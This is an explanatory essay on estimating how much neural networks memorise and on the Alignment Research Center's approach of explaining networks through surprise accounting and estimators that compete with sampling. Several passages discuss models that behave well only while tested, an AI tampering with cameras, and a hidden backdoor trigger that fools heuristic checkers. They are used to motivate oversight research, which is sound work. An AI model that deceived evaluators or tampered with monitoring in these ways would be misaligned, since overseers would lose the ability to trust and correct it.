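*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of a network's description without compressing its weights. The method is based on a hypothetical sender and receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each new token using the network's current predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it in the same way. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, and the total length of the messages is the sum of the losses on each token before the networks trained on it. Subtracting the length of the data when encoded with the final network's predictions leaves an estimate of the length of the network's description.

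For example, suppose a model trains on four batches of a million tokens each, with average losses of 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token. If the final loss is 3.5 bits per token, the batches exceed it by 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 6.5 million bits. On a graph of loss against tokens, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

When every batch contains new data, this area leaves out most one-off details. Storing a random string from the first batch doesn't help the network predict the second, so the loss curve stays flat. Learning a fact that appears in many documents does lower later losses, whether the fact is arbitrary or follows from a rule. The estimate therefore excludes much of what extraction tests look for, but includes many of the facts in Li's questions.

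This estimate is not a rigorous bound, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. If two descriptions need 100 and 90 bits, but the best available codes take 105 and 104, the calculation gives a difference of 1 bit instead of 10. Finzi and colleagues also give a rigorous version, in which a student network learns from tokens that a teacher network generates. The receiver doesn't need the teacher's training data, so each step adds only about as many bits as the difference between the two networks' predictions. The result is an explicit description of the student that is usually several times shorter than the first estimate suggests, but takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

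Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. The networks trained on text had the longest descriptions, and those trained on images had the shortest. In every case the network's description was a tiny fraction of the information in the data, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. These fractions describe the data and don't show what share of the network is memorised.

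The same method gives a formula for larger models. Suppose that the part of the loss due to limited data falls as (D/D₀)^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. If the model and the computing budget are large enough, the area under the curve is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

With β = 0.3, ten times as much data gives a description about five times as long. By this estimate, the description keeps growing with the dataset instead of converging to a fixed set of rules.

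A model can have a description much shorter than the estimate. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its weights take up megabytes, but the rules of chess, the training program and a random seed would be enough to reproduce them. Recovering the weights this way means repeating the whole training run. For a language model, such a description would usually be longer than the weights, because it would have to include the training text.

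### The bias towards simple functions

Several results suggest that networks favour simple functions even before training. For example, suppose a threshold unit has n yes/no inputs and each weight is chosen at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. The unit outputs 0 on every input exactly when all its weights are negative, which has probability 2^(−n). For seven inputs this is 1 in 128, whereas a truth table chosen by coin tosses would be all zeros with probability 2^(−128).

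The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If setting k bits of the weights fixes a network's function whatever the other bits are, then at least one in every 2^k weight settings produces that function. A random network is therefore far more likely to compute a given function that needs few weight bits than one that needs every bit to be right. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis sampled random weights for small multi-layer networks and found this kind of bias, with the most frequent functions having truth tables that compress well.

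Later work connects simplicity with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest possible weight norm for computing it satisfies

‖θ‖^p / δ^p ≈ K / log₂ K,

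where ‖θ‖^p is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information through its position as well as its value, and specifying one position among K takes about log₂ K bits. A function of a million bits would need about 50,000 such weights.

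The best possible solution under a well-chosen weight penalty is therefore close to the simplest function that explains the data, but training may not find it. Musat also considers drawing weights from a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, instead of choosing the best ones. The resulting probabilities of different functions probably don't match the theoretical ideal, in which each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability.

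A large model trained on the web may still be complex despite a bias towards simple functions. The bias only affects which function is found among those that fit the data, and there may be no simple function that fits. If the training text contains 100 million unrelated facts of 10 bits each, any function that reproduces them all has a complexity of about a billion bits or more. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had the same initial bias, and they still memorised the labels.

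Evidence from language models suggests that complexity grows with scale. Larger models answer more of Li's arbitrary questions, and the description lengths that Finzi and colleagues report increase with the amount of data. A language model may well follow short rules for arithmetic or grammar, but its whole function also includes everything it has stored about museums, bridges and computer scientists.

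### Why no overall range exists

There is no well-supported range for the share of a large language model that is memorised. The 22.5% ceiling applies to bits in the weights, while the 2.64% for OLMo 2 applies to passages from one source, so the two can't be the ends of a range. Cooper and colleagues also state that their test doesn't estimate how much a model has memorised in total.

To put them on the same scale, we would have to convert passages into bits. Suppose encoding a 50-token passage with a model takes 25 bits, but would take 125 bits if the model had not been trained on that passage. The model has then stored about 100 bits for the passage. Ten million different passages like this would take up a billion bits, which is 4% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.9% of the bits in its 16-bit weights.

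For a real model, the first of those code lengths is the hard one to find. It should come from an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the passage, but training a separate model for every passage is far too expensive. A model trained on different text is a cheaper substitute, but if it is worse at predicting language in general, the calculation counts that difference as memorisation. The total would also leave out facts that a model can state in new wording but has never stored as a passage.

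## Certifying behaviour that is part rule and part list

A certificate for a network can state a rule and list the inputs on which the rule fails, so certifying the network doesn't require an estimate of how much it has memorised. This works well when there are few exceptions, but someone still has to prove that the network follows the rule on every other input.

### The cost of the list

Suppose a yes/no function of 20 bits, which has 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, follows a short rule except on 1,000 inputs that have nothing in common. The list only has to contain these inputs, because the right answer on each is the opposite of the rule's. Writing each input out in full takes 20 bits, or 20,000 bits for all of them. The shorter encoding for lopsided tables works here too. There are about 2^11,470 ways to choose 1,000 of the inputs, so giving the number of exceptions and the position of the right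 set in a numbered list of all such sets takes about 11,500 bits. The truth table is about 91 times as long.

For most sets of exceptions, no encoding does appreciably better.

| Exceptions | Share of inputs | Bits if written out in full | Bits with the better encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 11,500 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 200,000 | 81,500 |
| 52,429 | 5% | 1,049,000 | 300,000 |
| 115,000 | 11% | 2,300,000 | 523,000 |
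| 262,144 | 25% | 5,243,000 | 851,000 |
| 524,288 | 50% | 10,486,000 | 1,049,000 |

A list that gives each exception in full is as long as the table once 5% of the inputs are exceptions. With the better encoding, the list is half as long as the table at 11% exceptions and reaches the table's full length only at 50%, where the rule does no better than a coin toss. The certificate must also state the rule, so if the rule takes 10,000 bits, the certificate stops being shorter than the table at about 44% exceptions.

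With more than two possible outputs, the list must also give the right answer for each exception. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this adds at most 15.6 bits per exception.

We could always shorten the list by building a few exceptions into a more complicated rule. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't determine where the rule should end, because it measures only the total length. ARC uses a related measure called sophistication. We can describe a string in two steps, first with a program for some set that contains it, and then with its position in that set. The string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest such program that leaves only random-looking bits for the second step. In the example, the set contains every table that differs from the rule on exactly 1,000 inputs. Its program consists of the rule and the number 1,000, and the 11,470 bits that give the table's position in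 the set have no pattern. A completely random table has almost no sophistication, because a very short program describes the set of all tables.

### Proving the rule for one network

The 11,500 bits describe a function, but they don't prove that a particular network computes it. There are only 2^20 inputs, so the checker can test this by running the network on all of them.

Suppose instead that the inputs have 200 bits. A list of 1,000 exceptions then takes about 191,500 bits, and the checker can quickly run the network on every input in the list. But this confirms only that the network breaks the rule on those inputs. For the nearly 2^200 others, the certificate needs a proof, based on the weights, that the network follows the rule. The length of that proof can't be inferred from the length of the list.

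The proof is easier if the network keeps its exceptions separate from its rule. For example, a ReLU unit can count how many input bits match a fixed 200-bit pattern and subtract 199, so that it outputs 1 on that pattern and 0 on every other input. A thousand such units could store the exceptions, and the last layer could reverse the rule's answer whenever one of them is active. A checker could read the patterns off the units' 200,000 weights and compare them with the list. It would then need a proof only that the rest of the network computes the rule.

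Training rarely separates the rule from the list so cleanly. Merullo and colleagues had to split whole weight matrices into components to separate memorised labels from general rules, and the separation was still imperfect. If a memorised answer shares weights with the rule, it may also change the output on other inputs, and a sound proof has to bound these changes.

For a share claim, the list may include inputs that aren't exceptions. If nobody can prove that the network follows the rule on some group of inputs, the certificate can count the whole group as errors, as the sub-cubic proofs for Max-of-K networks did. This weakens the guarantee but keeps it sound.

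### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting is a way to judge an explanation of a network by adding up the explanation's own cost and the cost of whatever it leaves unexplained, both in bits. Hilton introduced it in June 2024 in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

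The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the network that it relies on and that could have been false. A fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation is −log p, where p is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed behaviour.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves each feed the same eight bits through a tree of seven gates, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

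| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be 0 as 1, so 256 ones in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

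The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, both positions have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to give different outputs, which raises the probability of a 1 to 78%. Specifying the pattern takes 15 bits and saves just over 15, so the total hardly changes.

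In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, negating a circuit's inputs and swapping its ANDs and ORs gives the opposite output. The two halves therefore always have opposite outputs, so one of them outputs 1, which makes the final OR output 1. The pattern covers seven pairs of gates and takes seven bits to specify, and it leaves nothing about the output unexplained.

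Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation. A circuit chosen entirely at random would have this structure with probability 1 in 2^23. The 23 bits of the explanation match the amount of selection that went into the circuit, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The function itself has a much shorter description, "always 1". The 23 bits are needed to explain why this particular circuit computes it, and a rule with an exception list doesn't include that explanation.

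Surprise accounting also applies to networks that have memorised facts. An explanation that uses the way the network generalises may have a lower total surprise than a lookup table. If no explanation does, ARC considers the lookup table good enough.

In the example with 2^20 inputs, an explanation consisting of the rule and an error rate of 0.1% would leave about 11,500 bits of surprise, because it doesn't predict which inputs are the exceptions. Adding the exception list moves these bits into the explanation and leaves the total unchanged. Only a rule that predicts some of the exceptions can lower the total.

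The bit counts depend on the probabilities one assumes. Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely at every gate. If ANDs were ten times as common, recording that a gate is an OR would take about 3.5 bits instead of one. There is no agreed way to choose these probabilities for a trained network.

### Heuristic explanations and proofs

Knowing that the final gate is an OR makes the circuit's behaviour less surprising, but it doesn't prove what the circuit outputs on any input. ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess based on assuming that the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Such a guess may change when someone points out more structure.

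When researchers who study image classifiers find one curve-detecting unit that feeds into another, they often conclude that the first helps to activate the second. A proof would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, researchers assume that no such unit exists until someone finds one.

This assumption can make estimates much more accurate. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of a Max-of-K network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of allowing for the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds are.

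However, a checker that accepts heuristic explanations isn't sound. The earlier network outputs a certain token only if a hash of the prompt's first 200 bits equals a fixed value. If somebody chose that value at random, treating the hash as random gives the right answer, that the token never appears. But if somebody chose it by hashing a secret 200-bit string, the token appears whenever a prompt begins with that string. Nobody could tell from the weights how the value was chosen, so the heuristic estimate would be the same in both cases, and the checker would accept a false claim in the second.

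ARC hopes to get around such problems by observing training and recording new structure as it forms. Indistinguishability obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody with limited computing time can tell which of several equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. If somebody disguised a network's weights in this way, the usual methods of analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. A record of the training could still reveal the structure, but a user who receives only the finished network would have to trust whoever kept the record.

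### Surprise in trained networks

In January 2026, *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applied surprise accounting to small trained networks. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the bits of selection that training applied to its weights. The bits of selection can't exceed the size of the weights in bits.

The smallest network in the case study has ten weights. It takes two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. It is wrong on about one pair in 13,000. The network compares two scores whose difference is ax − by, where x and y are the inputs and a and b are positive. Both a and b depend on which of six regions of the plane contains (x, y). In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that the network is right. In the other two, a and b are equal to within one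 part in 2,048, so the network can fail only in a thin wedge next to the line x = y.

The explanation relies on the following facts:

- the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size (14 bits);
- which of a and b is larger in each of four regions (4 bits);
- the near-equality of a and b in the other two regions, at 11 bits each (22 bits).

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. The network itself takes 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal.

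Checking regions one by one doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and thinks it more or less understands the network. It doesn't yet understand a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute. One of them tracks the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest number. But most of the other units have many more connections, and the approximation errors add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

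Nobody has proved that the 432-weight network lacks a short explanation. Still, the difficulty is notable because the task follows a simple rule and involves no memorised facts about the world.

### Facts with no internal reason

Language models add a further difficulty because much of what they have learned has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president and people wrote about him. An explanation of GPT-2 can't include that history, so it has to treat the link between the two words as a brute fact. In the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi calls such a link an empirical regularity.

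Matolcsi asks which facts an explanation may take for granted. If it may take "Obama" for granted, it might also take for granted that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. Such an explanation would fit both a well-behaved model and one that only pretends to be well-behaved during tests, so we couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Demanding explanations for everything causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model has stored the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By ordinary standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. But finding the better explanation could take far more computation than training the model, and the theory of gravity plays no part in how the model works. At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how much they accounted for with a fixed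 amount of computation. Matolcsi doubted that anybody could define a suitable score.

A 2026 reply to Matolcsi gives ARC's newer position. Its author is almost certainly Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and now its executive director. The author mentions having come back to ARC and uses the distinctive phrase "testing computational machinery", which also appears in *Returning to ARC*, the August 2026 post that announced Christiano's return.

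The reply allows for brute facts in data from an unknown source, but requires an explanation for everything that follows from the network's weights and from known rules. ARC was once willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess. It now wants to use a model's weights to predict how much less often the model wins after losing its queen, more accurately than playing out games would.

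The method in the reply uses simple facts about the data as assumptions, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which a model can store in a tiny part of its weights. It wouldn't assume that the model always behaves nicely, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply accepts that the outputs of a randomly sampled function have no explanation shorter than the outputs themselves. But it argues that a model has to do interesting internal work to be misaligned, and that people can explain the machinery for planning, memory and inference that does this work.

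The statement about random functions restates the counting argument. That argument doesn't support the statement about planning and inference, which is still a hope that ARC hasn't yet tested on large models.

ARC also accepts ordinary sampling as a way to learn about the data. Only measurement can show how many users ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice. ARC considers sampling safe here because nobody has optimised nature to look good to people or to fool them, whereas training has optimised the model's weights to look good and possibly to fool people.

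A certificate about a network's outputs doesn't need to explain why "Obama" is the right answer. To check a claim about a single prompt, the checker can run the network. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 50,000^999 prompts of 1,000 tokens end in "Barack", so a single fact about the world affects too many truth-table entries for an exception list to include one by one. The list has to describe them with a small rule, such as "after 'Barack' in this kind of text, the next word is 'Obama'", and someone has to prove that rule from the weights too.

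Matolcsi raises a similar problem about models that use tools or employ other agents. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want it there. If an AI is guarding a diamond, it is not good enough to say that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond, because this would also be true of an AI that tampers with the cameras. The 2026 reply proposes learning facts about a model's environment by training a predictor on them, but ARC has done little work on this so far.

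### How large an explanation has to be

In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano hoped that explanations would be smaller than the models they explain, but gave a counterexample. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules. But a statistical pattern on a large random grid may occur because a particular arrangement of 250 cells keeps appearing, and describing that arrangement can take more bits than stating the rules.

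Such an arrangement affects the statistics only if it appears often enough by chance, so anyone who simulates as many random cells as the model does will probably come across it. Christiano concluded that finding an explanation might take no more computation than finding and running the model, even when the explanation is longer than the model.

The Kolmogorov complexity of the arrangement may still be small, because a short program could find it by simulating the grid. But a checker given only this program would have to repeat the search, so ARC has suggested explanations made of a series of programs, from a short, slow one to longer, faster ones.

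In an online discussion of interpretability, one commenter argued that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much smaller than the network itself. The manual for a ten-terabyte network would then take up ten terabytes, or about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might reduce this to 100,000 books. Another commenter replied that many uses don't need a full explanation. Detecting when a network's deceptive parts are active might require explaining only 0.0001% of it, or about ten of the original ten million books.

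### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turned the hope for explanations of about the network's size into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want to know the average output of a network with weights θ. Running it on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π, such that:

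- π is at most a constant factor longer than θ;
- given θ and π, the estimator is at least as accurate as sampling and takes about as much computing time, for every ε;
- the estimator is "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose we would expect an average output of 0 from a network's known structure, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2^n unless π contains a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

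The requirements so far would allow π to contain the average itself. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and π is too short to list the answers for every c.

ARC limits the length of π for two reasons. It wants to learn the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training the network takes. It also has an intuition, closely related to the no-coincidence conjecture, that an object containing far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

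Some of a network's behaviour may have no structure to explain. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument leads to an estimate of 50%. The output depends only on the first ten bits, and by chance it is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

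These 1,024 answers form an arbitrary list, but π doesn't have to contain it because the estimator can get each answer by running the circuit. Leaving the list out shortens the explanation but adds computing time. If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can assume that half of the remaining answers are 1. When the answers behave like coin tosses, its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

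The explanation π isn't a certificate, because a false π can lead the estimator to a wrong answer. ARC accepts this because some facts π must report may be hard to verify. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of weight settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Somebody who watched the training can report this, but may have no short way to prove it. A version with verifiable explanations would have to allow more computing time by a factor of the length of θ. For a network with a trillion parameters, that means at least a trillion times more, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

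One idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would make part of the explanation checkable. The explanation would be a compressed copy of the weights θ. The estimator would expand it, compare the result with θ, and then treat the compressed copy as random. This relies on the assumption that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow further compression. ARC says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) that this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a network might first compute some function of its own weights that is hard to reverse, and the important structure might appear only in the result.

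### Results for random networks

ARC has shown that, for one kind of network, an estimator can beat sampling at finding the average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers networks with random weights, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before.

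The method summarises the input distribution by its cumulants, then works out the cumulants for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. For the activation functions, it uses polynomial approximations and ignores cumulants above a chosen order. These are usually small in a wide random network, and tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate.

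For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about n/ε² steps. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a squared error of at most about 1/n². In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations. However, it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

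The advantage is even greater for rare events. A million samples will usually miss an output that occurs once in 100 million inputs. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. But the method is accurate only on average over random weights, so it may be inaccurate for a particular network. Even an accurate estimate of a tiny probability doesn't prove that the output never occurs.

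The method also depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may be large, and ignoring them would make the estimate inaccurate. ARC hopes to list these cumulants and update the list at each training step. This would be like a list of exceptions to the rule that high-order cumulants are negligible. ARC hasn't yet found a way to produce such a list.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published more general methods for averages of random products. *Competing with sampling* had already named two problems that such methods could handle: the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula, and the permanent of a random grid of 1s and −1s. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, also from 2026, offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks.

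Opinions differ on whether this approach will work for large trained models. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. In 2025, before ARC had most of these results, Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.
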